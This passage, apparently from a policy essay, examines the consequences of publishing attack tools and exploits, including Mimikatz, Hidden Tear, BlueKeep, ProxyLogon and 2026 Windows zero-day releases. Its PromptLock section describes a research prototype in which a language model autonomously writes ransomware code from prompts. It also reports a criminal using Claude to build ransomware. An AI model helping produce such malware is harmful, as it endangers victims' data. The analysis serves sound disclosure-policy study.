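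Microsoft's analysts found that NotPetya's password-stealing component had code similar to Mimikatz's. This component made the worm much harder to stop, because a stolen administrator's password worked even on fully patched machines, whereas EternalBlue worked only on machines that lacked a patch. An organisation that had installed every update could therefore still lose most of its network if the worm got into one computer where an administrator had logged in.

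A state that could plan NotPetya could surely have found passwords in Windows memory without Delpy, and may already have done so. But Comae saw many signs of haste in the worm, including buggy code, and a team in a hurry benefits from a tested tool. Mimikatz may have made NotPetya spread further or appear sooner, even if the attack was possible without it. The uplift was probably larger for ordinary criminals, who could use Delpy's research without repeating it.

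### Hidden Tear and EDA2

Utku Sen, a Turkish security researcher, published the source code for Hidden Tear, a complete ransomware program, on GitHub in August 2015. He described it as educational. As released, it encrypted only files in a folder named "test" and did nothing if the folder did not exist, according to Bonderud (2016). Anyone who could edit the source could remove that restriction.

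As a second, less visible safeguard, Sen had deliberately weakened Hidden Tear's encryption so that someone who knew about the flaw could unlock the files without paying. Business Insider's *A security researcher created a dangerous virus for fun* explains that he saw the program as bait. He expected script kiddies to choose his free code over other ransomware, and he planned to rescue their victims.

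At first this worked. In January 2016 the antivirus company Trend Micro found Cryptear.B, a criminal version of Hidden Tear, and Sen used the flaw to break its encryption, as SecurityWeek's *Encryption Flaw Used to Crack Cryptear Ransomware* reports. SecurityWeek also traced code from Hidden Tear to Linux.Encoder, which appeared in November 2015 with a flaw that let researchers recover the files.

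The plan made sense only if the criminals who used Sen's code would otherwise have used ransomware that nobody could break, which would have left their victims worse off. Some probably would have, but others probably used the code because it was free and would never have written or bought ransomware, so its release also created new victims. Nobody knows how many criminals were in each group. Bonderud counted 24 criminal variants of Sen's projects by February 2016, six months after the first release.

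Sen's second project, EDA2, had no flaw in its encryption. It encrypted each victim's key with a second, stronger method, so researchers could not work out the key from the files. EDA2 also came with software for a control server where the criminals would store their victims' keys, and Sen hid a secret account there as a safeguard. Softpedia's *Security researcher claims political harassment* contrasts this with Hidden Tear, where the victim's own computer held everything a rescuer needed. The EDA2 safeguard worked only if the criminals' server was running.

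In January 2016 criminals used EDA2 to make ransomware called Magic. They put the control server on a free web-hosting service, which suspended the account after a complaint and deleted its data, including all the keys. Softpedia's *EDA2 open source ransomware code used in real life attacks* concluded that nobody could recover the files, not even the criminals. Getting a criminal server taken down is normally the right thing to do, but Sen's design kept the keys on the server, so taking it down harmed the victims. The person who complained presumably didn't know this.

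Then the criminals tried to blackmail Sen. Tripwire's *Hidden Tear Project* reports that they joined a discussion of Magic on a security forum and offered to help all the victims for free if Sen took down his code and paid them three bitcoins. Either they had kept a copy of the keys or they were bluffing. SecurityWeek's *Malware Developers Blackmail Creator of Open-Source Ransomware* reports that Sen had already removed EDA2 and admitted a mistake. He later withdrew Hidden Tear too.

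The withdrawal came too late to matter much because several people had already copied the code and put it back online. *Ransomware*, a database kept by the security company WatchGuard, attributes damage to hundreds of known variants and records an apology from Sen. In a separate entry on Hidden Tear, WatchGuard reports that attackers had removed the means of recovery from the code and were still using variants.

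EDA2's hidden account worked in at least one later case. According to SecurityWeek, after researchers recognised another piece of ransomware as a version of EDA2, Sen logged in to the criminals' server and retrieved every key, and the victims got their files decrypted for free. The press had already explained the trick in detail by then, so these criminals either had not read about it or did not know how to remove it.

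Hidden Tear did little to help defenders. It could teach a student how ransomware works, but companies already knew criminals could encrypt files, and Sen had not found a flaw for anyone to patch.

### PromptLock

On 27 August 2025 ESET (2025), a Slovak antivirus company, announced that it had discovered the first ransomware powered by AI and named it PromptLock. PromptLock carried plain-language prompts that it sent to a freely available language model, which wrote small programs on the spot to search the victim's files and then copy or encrypt them. Ordinary ransomware carries its instructions with it. The programs could run on Windows, macOS and Linux. According to ESET's *First known AI-powered ransomware uncovered* (2025), PromptLock also seemed meant to destroy files, but its makers had apparently not finished that part.

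Researchers at New York University, including the doctoral student Md Raz, built PromptLock as a prototype called Ransomware 3.0. They described it in a paper published in the same week as ESET's announcement. They wanted to show that a language model could carry out a whole ransomware attack without a human directing it. SC Media's *Novel PromptLock ransomware developed by NYU researchers* reports that they automated examining the target, writing the malicious code and handling the extortion. They believed they were the first to demonstrate such an attack as a closed loop, with no human intervention between stages. Because the language model was free to use, an attacker would not have needed an account with an AI company, which might have noticed the attack and closed the account.

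The team had caused the confusion by uploading the prototype to VirusTotal, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*. VirusTotal is a Google-owned website where anyone can have a suspicious file scanned, and antivirus analysts study what people submit. ESET's analysts found the file there without knowing who had written it. *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, from NYU's Tandon engineering school, says that ESET learned who had two days after its announcement. ESET published a correction on 3 September.

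Some reports exaggerated ESET's mistake. Tom's Hardware's *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project* said ESET had claimed to find the program in the wild, but ESET's original press release already called it a proof of concept. Security Boulevard's *NYU Scientists Develop, ESET Detects First AI-Powered Ransomware* (2025) quotes two ESET researchers who maintained that PromptLock was still the first known case of AI-powered ransomware, which is true if a laboratory prototype counts.

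According to NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware*, the prototype would not work outside a laboratory, but Raz warned that real attackers were probably developing something similar. Google's analysts soon observed malware in real attacks that queried language models while it ran, which at least partly bore out the warning. NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* presents this as confirmation. The university has an interest in that reading, and the finding does not show that any attacker copied Ransomware 3.0 or automated an attack from beginning to end.

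Criminals had also begun using AI in a simpler way. Infosecurity Magazine's *First AI-powered ransomware* describes a criminal who used Anthropic's model Claude to develop, improve and distribute several versions of ransomware. He needed the model only while writing the programs. He did this before anyone outside the university could have learned from the prototype, so criminals were already exploring AI ransomware independently, and the NYU work probably sped them up very little. It gave antivirus companies an early specimen, much as the zines once had, though ESET would have lost less time if the file had been labeled as a prototype.

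### Who could fix the problem, and what the safeguards were worth

Firesheep and Mimikatz did more for defence than the two ransomware projects because each put pressure on somebody who could fix the problem. Facebook could encrypt all its users' connections by changing its own servers. Microsoft could change Windows, although the change reached people only as they replaced or reconfigured old machines. No company could have responded to Hidden Tear by making ransomware impossible. Every organisation had to protect its own files, for example by keeping backups, and most already had good reason to do so. In PromptLock's case, makers of AI models can train them to refuse to help with ransomware, but they can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

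Fixes could be slow even when one party was responsible for them. Butler expected websites to need time, but Facebook took almost three years to protect everyone, and Firesheep was free to download throughout. Both he and Delpy released complete tools when a less convenient demonstration might have informed the same engineers. Butler had the better excuse, because several such demonstrations had already failed to get the websites to act, and Firesheep put pressure on them largely because a journalist or senator could use it. Microsoft's engineers did not need a polished program to understand what Delpy had found, and his case for publication rested more on the criminals who might already have the tool.

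Neither Firesheep nor Mimikatz contained a safeguard, and a safeguard would have weakened Butler's argument because he wanted people to see a real account open. Like the five bytes that Burger left out of his Vienna listing, Sen's safeguards stopped only people who used the code exactly as they found it, since anyone who could program could remove them. Sen could also hardly use the hidden ones to rescue victims without revealing that a rescue was possible. After he broke Cryptear.B, any criminal who followed the news knew to repair the encryption.

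The NYU team's prototype was safer in one respect, because the file on VirusTotal was a finished program that did not work elsewhere, rather than source code that others were invited to build on. But anyone who took the file apart, as Bates did with Virdem, would find the most important instructions written in ordinary English, and rewriting a sentence takes much less skill than rewriting an encryption routine.

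## Exploit code held back or taken down: BlueKeep and ProxyLogon

Researchers with a working exploit can keep it private, as Last Stage of Delirium did before Blaster, and a website that hosts exploit code can remove it. In 2019 several organisations withheld their exploits for BlueKeep, a Windows flaw, for months. In 2021 GitHub, which Microsoft owns, took down a researcher's code for ProxyLogon, a group of flaws in Microsoft's email server software. Attackers do not seem to have had a BlueKeep exploit when researchers decided to withhold theirs, but they had been using ProxyLogon for two months before GitHub removed the code.

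### BlueKeep

BlueKeep was a flaw in Remote Desktop Services, the part of Windows that lets people control a computer remotely. Microsoft released patches on 14 May 2019, even for Windows XP and other versions it no longer supported. An attacker needed neither a password nor any action by the user, so Microsoft's *Prevent a worm by updating Remote Desktop Services (CVE-2019-0708)* (2019) called the flaw "wormable". Two weeks later, Microsoft warned people again in *A reminder to update your systems to prevent a worm* (2019), which cited WannaCry, a ransomware worm that infected hundreds of thousands of computers in May 2017. WannaCry appeared almost two months after Microsoft patched the flaw it used, and four weeks after someone published the EternalBlue exploit. Government agencies, including the US National Security Agency, also urged people to install the BlueKeep patch.

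Microsoft gave no technical details, so anyone who wanted an exploit had to work backwards from the patch. Help Net Security's *BlueKeep RDP flaw* (2019) reported that by late May many security companies had done so without sharing the results. Scammers were selling fake exploits, which suggests that buyers could not easily get a real one. Researchers instead published rules for detecting attacks, along with scanners that checked whether a machine was vulnerable. The scanners were the closest thing to partial exploit code, because a scan looked much like the real attack on a network and the researcher who wrote one scanner also wrote the code that later became the first widely available exploit.

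On 1 July the British security company Sophos released a video of its exploit taking over a computer (Goettl, 2019, *BlueKeep, the Global Cyber Security Threat We Can Still Prevent*). The US Department of Homeland Security also had a working exploit. Later in July a company made one available to paying customers in a commercial product. On 6 September, 115 days after the patch, Rapid7 announced the first free public version in *Initial Metasploit Exploit Module for BlueKeep (CVE-2019-0708)* (2019). It was a module for Metasploit, a toolkit that Rapid7 develops with volunteers and that both security testers and criminals use. Rapid7 argued that defenders who rely on free tools need access to the same exploits as attackers, and it wanted volunteers to help make the module more reliable.

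Several groups scanned the internet during these months for machines that were still vulnerable:

| Date in 2019 | Vulnerable machines found | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | About 950,000 | Robert Graham |
| 31 May | 972,829 | Bitsight |
| 2 July | 805,665 | Bitsight |
| 23 July | 788,214 | Bitsight |
| Early September | Just over 1 million | BinaryEdge |

The September figure comes from a different scanner, so it does not show that the number rose. None of the scans could detect machines inside company networks. In May, Graham also found about 1.5 million patched machines, so more than half of those he could classify already had the patch after two weeks (Tkachenko, 2019, *Roughly 950,000 Systems are Still Vulnerable to BlueKeep*). Dahlberg (2019) calculated in *State of BlueKeep Exposure & Insight Into Affected Systems* that the number of vulnerable machines fell by about 5,244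 a day in June but by only 831 a day in the first three weeks of July.

### The first BlueKeep attacks

Microsoft's *The new CVE-2019-0708 RDP exploit attacks, explained* (2019) reports that crashes of the remote desktop service rose from about 10 to 100 a day from the date Rapid7 released its module. Security staff trying out the module probably caused some of these crashes. The first known attack came on 23 October. Kevin Beaumont, the British researcher who had named BlueKeep, ran a network of honeypots, decoy computers that record attacks. They had crashed 66 times by 2 November, according to TechTarget, and he asked Marcus Hutchins of the security company Kryptos Logic to find out why.

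Hutchins found code in a crashed machine's memory that matched the Metasploit module. Where the exploit worked, it installed a program that used the victim's processor to mine cryptocurrency for the attackers. Kryptos Logic's *BlueKeep (CVE 2019-0708) exploitation spotted in the wild* (2019) concluded that a low-level attacker had probably scanned the internet and used ready-made tools. Microsoft linked the attacks to people who were already running a similar campaign in September without BlueKeep. The module seems to have given existing criminals another way to break into computers, and they did not use it for long. Beaumont said all the BlueKeep attacks he could see stopped once he wrote about them.

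The module also helped defenders. Microsoft's security software could detect it from early September, weeks before the attacks on Beaumont's honeypots. But the attacks did not frighten many more people into patching. Kopriva (2019), in *Did the recent malicious BlueKeep campaign have any positive impact*, found that the share of exposed machines that were vulnerable kept falling at about the same rate after the news broke as before.

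### Why no worm came

Graham had predicted in May that hackers would have a robust exploit within a month or two and "cause havoc". This did not happen, perhaps because the researchers' silence gave defenders time. It may also have been that a reliable exploit was hard to build, so a worm was unlikely whatever the researchers did.

The second explanation fits what happened after September better. The exploit code was public by then and hundreds of thousands of machines were still vulnerable, but no worm appeared. Rapid7's module needed a person to specify how the target's memory was arranged, which depended on the version of Windows and on whether the machine was physical or virtual, and a wrong answer crashed the target. The exploit worked on server versions of Windows only if someone had changed a particular setting. A worm would have to get all this right by itself on one machine after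 another. Each crash would leave it with one fewer machine to spread from and might alert the owner.

Withholding exploit code probably did keep out the people behind the October attacks, though, since they used the public module and nobody had reported attacks before it came out. The two explanations support each other here, because keeping an exploit private helps most when few others can build one. BlueKeep was harder to exploit than the flaw behind Blaster, but several companies still managed it within two weeks, so withholding code could hardly have stopped a well-funded attacker. Such an attacker might also have used BlueKeep unnoticed. Microsoft warned that a successful attack could leave no obvious traces, and the October attacks were discovered because their unreliable exploit caused crashes.

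Kryptos Logic suggested that attackers may also have waited because they expected only one chance to use BlueKeep on a large scale and nobody wanted to go first.

Whatever the reason, defenders made little use of the delay after the first weeks, which were much more valuable. At the July rate, withholding exploit code for another month would have protected about 25,000 of the nearly 800,000 machines still exposed.

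The private exploits could help separate the two explanations. If Sophos's exploit worked on most ordinary machines in June, secrecy mattered more than difficulty. If it often crashed them too, difficulty was the main obstacle. Trend Micro's *BlueKeep Exploit Will Get an Update Following Recent Attacks* reported that Rapid7 was about to improve its module in November. A jump in attacks after that update, rather than after the original release, would also point to difficulty. To measure what defenders gained, researchers would need to follow individual machines. Dark Reading's *800K Systems Still Vulnerable to BlueKeep* reports Bitsight's estimate that owners had patched only about 850 of the 5,225 machines that became safe from attack over the internet each day in June. The rest had probably stopped accepting remote desktop connections from the internet, and a worm that got into the owner's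 network another way could still have infected them.

### ProxyLogon

On 5 January 2021, Orange Tsai, a researcher at the Taiwanese security company DEVCORE, reported two flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server program, to Microsoft. Somebody else was already exploiting them, and the security company Volexity later found signs of attacks from 3 January. ESET's *Exchange servers under siege* (2021) considered whether the attackers had discovered the flaws independently or learned of them through a leak. Microsoft reportedly investigated how attackers had come to use the same exploit that Tsai had sent it.

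Microsoft planned to release a patch on 9 March but brought it forward to 2 March after attackers began scanning the whole internet for Exchange servers at the end of February. ESET found that at least four espionage groups besides the original attackers had used the exploit before the patch was released, so they could not have worked it out from the patch. Many more groups began using it the day after the release. Attackers installed web shells, small programs that let an intruder control a server even after its owner installs the patch. KrebsOnSecurity (2021) reported on 5 March that at least 30,000 American organisations and hundreds of thousands worldwide had such back doors.

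On 10 March Nguyen Jang, a researcher in Vietnam, posted exploit code on GitHub that combined two of the flaws, along with an explanation in Vietnamese. He had broken the code on purpose, but three researchers told The Record, a security news site, that it worked after some adjustments. Jang told VICE (*Researcher publishes code to exploit Microsoft Exchange vulnerabilities on GitHub*) that he wanted to give people a last chance to patch their servers "before everything go burning". GitHub removed the code within hours because attackers were exploiting the flaws, and Jang said he was fine with the removal.

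Many other researchers were angrier than Jang. Dave Kennedy, whose security company was helping victims, objected that Microsoft had removed a researcher's code for a flaw that Microsoft had already patched in its own product. Others accused GitHub of a double standard because it hosted exploits for other companies' software. Hutchins replied that GitHub had removed exploits for other companies' software too, and doubted that Microsoft had been involved. He said more than 50,000 servers were still unpatched and called the release of a complete attack reckless, according to Packet Storm's *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities* (2021). Tavis Ormandy of Project Zero admitted that sharing such tools with professionals also meant sharing them with attackers, but thought the benefits were worth it.

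Katie Moussouris, another security executive, argued that exploit code can give organisations the push they need to patch. In CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher’s Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate*, other analysts answered that some small organisations could not patch quickly, however frightened they were. The counts of unpatched servers give little sign that publication sped up patching. Nearly 400,000 Exchange servers needed the patch when it came out, and about 100,000 still lacked it on 9 March, the day before Jang published. By 12 March, Microsoft counted 82,000. Most owners had therefore patched before any exploit code was public, and patching had already slowed by then. The remaining owners may have been the ones who found patching hardest.

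### Attacks before and after the code appeared

Attacks on Exchange increased after Jang published. The security company Check Point saw 700 attempts on 11 March and more than 7,200 on 15 March among the organisations it monitored (Balmas, Finkelsteen and colleagues, 2021, *Exploits on Organizations Worldwide Grow Tenfold after Microsoft’s Revelation of Four Zero-days*). Over the weekend between those dates, another researcher released a version that needed very little modification. Will Dormann of CERT/CC tested it and said that attacks were now within the reach of script kiddies. On 18 March, a ransomware program called Black Kingdom began to hit unpatched servers. In *Black Kingdom ransomware begins appearing on Exchange servers*, Loman called it rudimentary and amateurish, which is consistent with attackers who needed someone else's exploit.

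None of this proves that the published code caused the increase. Check Point counted attempts rather than successful break-ins, and any skilled attacker could use Microsoft's patch, released on 2 March, as a starting point for an exploit. Criminals were also active before Jang published. ESET saw a group installing cryptocurrency miners on Exchange servers on 5 March, though the group may have used web shells left by others. Samples of DearCry, the first ransomware in these attacks, date from 9 March.

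*Is it OK to publish PoC exploits for vulnerabilities and patches?* (2021), an opinion piece in Help Net Security by employees of the security company Radware, blames publication more directly, saying that four of ten advanced groups emerged after the code appeared. That is hard to reconcile with ESET's report, which had already identified more than ten groups on the day Jang published. The published code probably made more difference to unskilled latecomers. By the time they arrived, most of the known damage had already occurred and about four fifths of the servers had the patch.

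An exploit for ProxyLogon was also much easier to build than one for BlueKeep, because it relied on mistakes in the program's logic rather than on the arrangement of memory. DEVCORE warned on its ProxyLogon website that attackers could easily reproduce a reliable exploit. The security company Praetorian published how it had rebuilt most of the attack by comparing the software before and after the patch. Jang's code therefore saved an attacker less work than a good BlueKeep exploit would have.

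### Who could enforce restraint

Only the disapproval of other researchers discouraged anyone from publishing a BlueKeep exploit. Nobody could order Rapid7 to keep its module private, and one company's decision to publish was enough to end the restraint. Even so, exploits stayed private for more than three months after the first ones were built, partly because the companies that could build them had reputations to protect and customers whom a worm might harm.

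GitHub could remove the code only from its own site, whereas an AI laboratory that keeps a model on its own computers can cut off access everywhere. By 12 March, two days after the removal, copies of Jang's code were available on GitLab, a competing site, according to Vumetric's *Microsoft's GitHub under fire after disappearing proof-of-concept exploit* (2021). In *ProxyLogon PoC becomes a game of whack-a-mole* (2021), Malwarebytes sympathised with the removal but thought criminals would get such code anyway. Tenable complained in *GitHub’s Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* that the removal had stopped defenders from studying the code while attacks continued. Since copies were so easy to find, the removal can't have delayed defenders or attackers for long.

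Another vendor that month could not keep the details of a flaw secret for much longer. The network equipment maker F5 announced a patch for a serious flaw on 10 March and withheld the details to give customers time to install it. Radware employees say that several researchers worked out the flaw from the patch and published exploits by 15 March, and that mass scanning for vulnerable devices followed within three days.

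At the end of April, GitHub asked for comments on new rules. In *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021), published on 4 June, it explicitly allowed exploit code and malware for research and promised authors a way to appeal. GitHub kept the right to restrict such code in rare cases of very widespread abuse, when attackers are using its site to deliver the code. In those cases, it says it will usually require a login to see the code and will remove it only as a last resort.

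These rules would have made it harder for GitHub to justify removing Jang's code, because attackers were exploiting Exchange but nobody had shown that they were getting the exploit from GitHub. Restrictions under the rules are also not meant to keep copies off the site permanently. Later in 2021, Radware's employees could find dozens of ProxyLogon exploits on GitHub.

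## Windows and open-source exploits published without warning in 2026

Nguyen Jang published his ProxyLogon code eight days after Microsoft released the patch. In early April 2026, a researcher calling himself Nightmare Eclipse published a working exploit for a Windows zero-day, a flaw that Microsoft had not yet patched. He published many more, often on the day of Microsoft's monthly updates. Cyderes (2026), a security company that analysed his work, counted fourteen releases by early September. In late June, somebody else published more than 30 zero-day exploits for open-source software without telling its maintainers.

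### Fourteen exploits in five months

Most of Nightmare Eclipse's exploits let someone who already has an ordinary user's access to a Windows computer take full control of it. An attacker has to get in some other way first, for example with a stolen password, so a worm like Blaster could not spread using these exploits alone. They are still valuable to intruders because they can supply the administrator rights that tools such as Mimikatz require.

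The first release, BlueHammer, misused Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows. The American security company Huntress dates BlueHammer's publication to 2 April, while RH-ISAC, through which retailers and hotels share security warnings, gives 3 April in *BlueHammer Windows Local Privilege Escalation Zero-Day Publicly Released* (2026). RH-ISAC adds that a separate repository offered a documented rewrite with a ready-built program, so attackers did not need to compile the code.

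| Exploit | Published in 2026 | Patch | First known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueHammer | 2 or 3 April | April monthly update | 10 April |
| RedSun and UnDefend | By 16 April | 21 May | 16 April |
| YellowKey and GreenPlasma | By mid-May | June monthly update | None known |
| MiniPlasma | By 19 May | None by 28 May | None known |
| RoguePlanet | 9 June | July | None known |
| ShieldBreak | 11 August | 3 September | None known |
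| FalconFlank, GreenSection and PrettyPrague | 29 August to 3 September | None by 4 September | None by 4 September |
| HardBreacher | 29 August to 3 September | By 4 September | None by 4 September |

The remaining two of the fourteen releases are GreatXML and LegacyHive. *Microsoft's bug-hunting nemesis extends vendetta with more zero-day attacks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported GreatXML in June, and LegacyHive came out later in the summer.

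Several exploits showed that Microsoft's earlier fixes had failed. MiniPlasma used a flaw reported in 2020 that Microsoft had supposedly fixed. Daily Security Review's *RoguePlanet Zero-Day Gives Attackers SYSTEM on Patched Windows* (2026) reports that RoguePlanet appeared on the day Microsoft patched YellowKey and GreenPlasma. Microsoft fixed RoguePlanet in July, and in August the researcher published ShieldBreak, which bypassed the fix. Will Dormann and Kevin Beaumont, who had also studied ProxyLogon and BlueKeep, confirmed that ShieldBreak worked, according to iTnews' *Vengeful researcher drops ShieldBreak Windows zero-day on Patch Wednesday* (2026).

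Microsoft fixed ShieldBreak on 3 September. Five days later he published ShieldCrash, which he said got round that fix too. In SecurityWeek's *New ‘ShieldCrash’ Zero-Day Exploit Targets Microsoft Defender* (2026), Ensar Seker of the security company SOCRadar suggests that Microsoft may need to redesign this part of Defender instead of patching one route at a time.

Publication put Microsoft under pressure, and it patched most of the flaws in the table within about five weeks, much faster than it had patched the flaw behind Sasser. But the failed repair of RoguePlanet suggests that quick patches don't always fully fix a flaw. Someone could have told Microsoft privately that its repair was incomplete, but its customers would probably not have found out.

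### The attacks on BlueHammer, RedSun and UnDefend

The best evidence of misuse comes from Huntress, which monitors its customers' computers for intruders. On 10 April Defender blocked a program on one of those computers, and Huntress confirmed that somebody had built it from the public BlueHammer code. That was about a week after the code's publication and a few days before Microsoft's April updates. On 16 April Huntress saw intruders run RedSun, another exploit for taking full control, and UnDefend, which, while running, stops Defender from using new updates.

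The intruders had probably got in through a compromised account on the victim's VPN. They typed their commands by hand and made mistakes that suggested they did not really know how to use UnDefend. None of the three tools seems to have worked. The intruders could hardly have found the flaws themselves, so publication gave them exploits they would otherwise have lacked. But they were already inside the network, and there is no sign that the exploits helped them.

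Other accounts make the attacks sound more successful. Expert Insights' *Six Windows Zero-Days Dropped Without Warning Show the Cracks in Coordinated Disclosure* (2026) describes weeks of active exploitation before Microsoft patched RedSun and UnDefend. Barracuda's *Nightmare-Eclipse* (2026) repeats a report that attackers were combining the exploits to install ransomware. Both also rely on Huntress, as does Windows Report's *Three Zero-Day Exploits Actively Used in the Wild to Target Windows Systems*.

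CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added the RedSun and UnDefend flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 20 May and gave federal agencies until 3 June to deal with them. The listing supports the claim that attackers used the flaws, but it does not include the number of victims or whether the attacks succeeded.

Defenders also used the published code. Microsoft Defender could recognise BlueHammer by 10 April, before a patch was available. Such detection protects people only against attackers who use the code largely unchanged, as the first known attackers did.

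Microsoft credited two other researchers, Zen Dodd and Yuanpei Xu, with discovering the flaw that BlueHammer exploits. Barracuda suggests that either they had found it independently or Microsoft did not want to credit someone who had published without warning. Independent discovery would help explain why Microsoft patched BlueHammer in less than two weeks but took at least five weeks to patch RedSun and UnDefend. If Microsoft was already working on the patch, publishing BlueHammer did little to speed it up and exposed users in the meantime.

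### Did it matter how much he published?

Attackers began using the first three exploits within days, but there are no confirmed reports of attacks using the others. Burnel's *Windows Zero-Days* (2026) reported in mid-September that three of the flaws were on CISA's list. Two months later, TechSpot's *New Windows zero-day turns Microsoft's own security fix into a path* (2026) also counted three earlier Defender exploits by the researcher that had been used in real attacks.

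One possible explanation is that he released less in some of the later cases. He published LegacyHive in crippled form, and GreenPlasma was partial code that a capable attacker would have had to develop further. The four exploits published between 29 August and 3 September attacked products from CrowdStrike, NVIDIA, Avast and Kaspersky, and three of them had limitations. GreenSection, the NVIDIA exploit, only caused a crash. HardBreacher, the Kaspersky exploit, was unstable. FalconFlank worked only if the customer had turned on a particular CrowdStrike feature, and the researcher thought CrowdStrike's software would probably detect the released version.

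If completeness decided whether attackers used an exploit, MiniPlasma, RoguePlanet and ShieldBreak should have attracted them too. ThaiCERT's *New “MiniPlasma” Windows Zero-Day Vulnerability Could Allow SYSTEM Privilege Escalation* (2026) warned that MiniPlasma's source code and a finished program were both public and that the exploit worked on fully updated computers. RoguePlanet and ShieldBreak could also give an attacker full control of an up-to-date machine.

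We can learn even less from the four exploits published around the start of September. Cyderes had found no confirmed attacks by 4 September, but by then FalconFlank had been public for one day and the others for no more than six. BlueHammer had been public for at least a week before Huntress saw it. Kaspersky also delivered a fix through an automatic update within days, while Gen Digital, which owns Avast, was still working on a patch.

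Attackers might have ignored an exploit for several other reasons. YellowKey, which bypasses Windows disk encryption, requires physical access to the computer. The products attacked in September are on fewer machines than Defender, which is part of Windows. An intruder needs only one way to take full control and may already have had another. Some attacks may also have gone unnoticed. Huntress could identify the April attacks partly because the intruders had kept names close to those in the public repositories, which a more careful attacker would have changed.

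So the comparison fits the idea that partial code does less harm, but can't establish it. Firesheep is a better guide to the effect of a finished tool, because the attack became easier while little else changed.

### The researcher's dispute with Microsoft

Microsoft (2026) replied at length on 27 May, after the sixth release. It wrote that publishing exploit code for unpatched flaws in this way was "never justifiable" and that its teams were working around the clock on updates. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft had also disabled the researcher's accounts on GitHub and on Microsoft's own portal for reporting vulnerabilities.

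The same post said that Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit would continue to bring cases against attackers and "those that enable their criminal activity". Many security researchers objected. On 1 June the company said it did not intend to take action against researchers who find vulnerabilities and publish their results (Martin, 2026, *Microsoft says it will not pursue security researchers after zero-day backlash*). An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argued that references to criminal enforcement can make even a well-meaning researcher consult a lawyer before reporting a flaw, which leaves defenders less time to respond.

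Closing the accounts did not stop the releases. By September he was using another GitHub account and keeping copies on servers elsewhere.

His reasons were unclear at first. Barracuda quotes an early post in which he said someone had broken an agreement and "left me homeless with nothing". Huntress thought he was frustrated with how Microsoft handled vulnerability reports. He also made threats. The Record reports that he promised to make sure "your bones are shattered" on 14 July, the day of that month's updates.

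In September he identified himself as Abdelhamid Naceri, who had worked on vulnerabilities at Microsoft's security response centre in Germany. According to Burnel's summary of his account, Microsoft called him to a meeting in September 2024 and told him he would lose his job because he had harmed customers. He was later told by email that the company was concerned he had shared information about a vulnerability with outsiders. He says nobody told him which vulnerability, when he was supposed to have shared it, or with whom.

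He says Microsoft eventually offered him €55,000 and a year's salary to leave, and that he refused and now regrets it. He sued for unfair dismissal in Cologne and lost, at a cost of more than $200,000. Microsoft had not publicly responded to his account when Burnel wrote.

Naceri said he released the exploits to protest his dismissal and on behalf of other employees whom Microsoft had laid off. He said the releases were "never about the bounties", the rewards companies pay for reported flaws. Schneier had defended full disclosure as a way to get flaws repaired, but even quick repairs would not have resolved Naceri's grievance. The releases also put Microsoft's customers at risk, who had no part in the dispute.

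The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings on to vendors, had credited him with discoveries since 2020. He could presumably have kept reporting through it without dealing with Microsoft directly. That would have done little for his protest, but it would have given Microsoft time to write patches before attackers had the code.

Nightmare Eclipse kept releasing exploits after he gave his name. Kovacs (2026), in *Nightmare Eclipse Drops New Microsoft Defender Exploit After Revealing Identity*, reported another Defender exploit on 22 September. On 10 November, again the day Microsoft released its updates, Nightmare Eclipse published SignDrop. Dormann got it to work only on computers that had that year's major Windows 11 update and had been set up more than 90 days earlier, and just one of his machines qualified. Microsoft told reporters that it had seen no attacks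 and that Defender already blocked the exploit. TechSpot expected no patch before 8 December.

### Exploitarium

On 27 June 2026, someone using the name bikini published about 15 exploits for open-source programs on GitHub in a collection called Exploitarium, which grew to more than 30 within days. The affected software included the Linux kernel, the VLC media player, the file compression program 7-Zip and the programming language PHP. Bikini had no quarrel with the maintainers, but confirmed in an interview with Poireault (2026), *Researcher Explains Release of Undisclosed Zero-Day Exploits*, that none of them had received any warning.

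Bikini claimed to have used OpenAI's models and tools to automate fuzzing, which finds flaws by feeding a program large amounts of random or malformed data until something breaks. Fuzzing is much older than these models, but automating the whole process lets one person search many projects at once. Each project's maintainers still have to examine and repair their own code. Expert Insights had warned a month earlier that AI could make releases like Naceri's far more common, because coordinated disclosure assumes that few people can find serious flaws.

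Bikini had reported flaws privately in the past but thought live exploits were the best way for people to learn and "become allured into the field". Bikini argued that reading about an exploit that no longer works is less interesting, and that having to install outdated software to try it puts beginners off. In the repository, bikini also invited readers to register the vulnerabilities themselves.

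This is a weak reason for giving maintainers no notice. A beginner who can run an exploit can usually install last month's version of a free program, so a short delay would have let learners practise almost as easily, without giving criminals an attack on everyone else's current software. Bikini's point is stronger against delays of a year or more, after which the old version may be hard to run.

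The most serious flaw was in libssh2, a component that many programs use to make encrypted connections to other computers. It could let an attacker run code without logging in, and it scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity. Another researcher, Tristan Madani, had independently found it and reported it to the security company VulnCheck, which disclosed it through formal channels. The flaw would therefore have become public without bikini, though perhaps without a working exploit. When Poireault wrote on 2 July, the maintainers had fixed the flaw in their development code but had not yet released a version containing the fix.

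Ethan Andrews, an analyst at the American manufacturer Federal Signal, told Poireault that attackers were already exploiting the libssh2 flaw. The article gives no victim, date or description of an attack, and cites no second source. Even if he is right, the attackers could have started from VulnCheck's disclosure instead of bikini's code. The evidence is much weaker than for BlueHammer, where investigators had the attackers' program and could match it to the published code.

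Andrews is also the clearest example of a defender using the collection. He wrote 44 detection rules, which search an organisation's security records for signs of an attack, and shared them with others. The rules run in Microsoft's monitoring tools, so they help organisations that have those tools and staff to watch them, but not a person at home with an old copy of VLC.

Twelve other flaws from the collection had received official catalogue numbers by early July, and maintainers had patched some of them. They ranged from a crash in the network scanner Nmap to a flaw in a web browser that could let an attacker run code. Publication probably got some flaws fixed sooner, since the maintainers may not have known about them before. But private reports could have done the same, and bikini had not tried sending any.

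### What exploit authors say about their work

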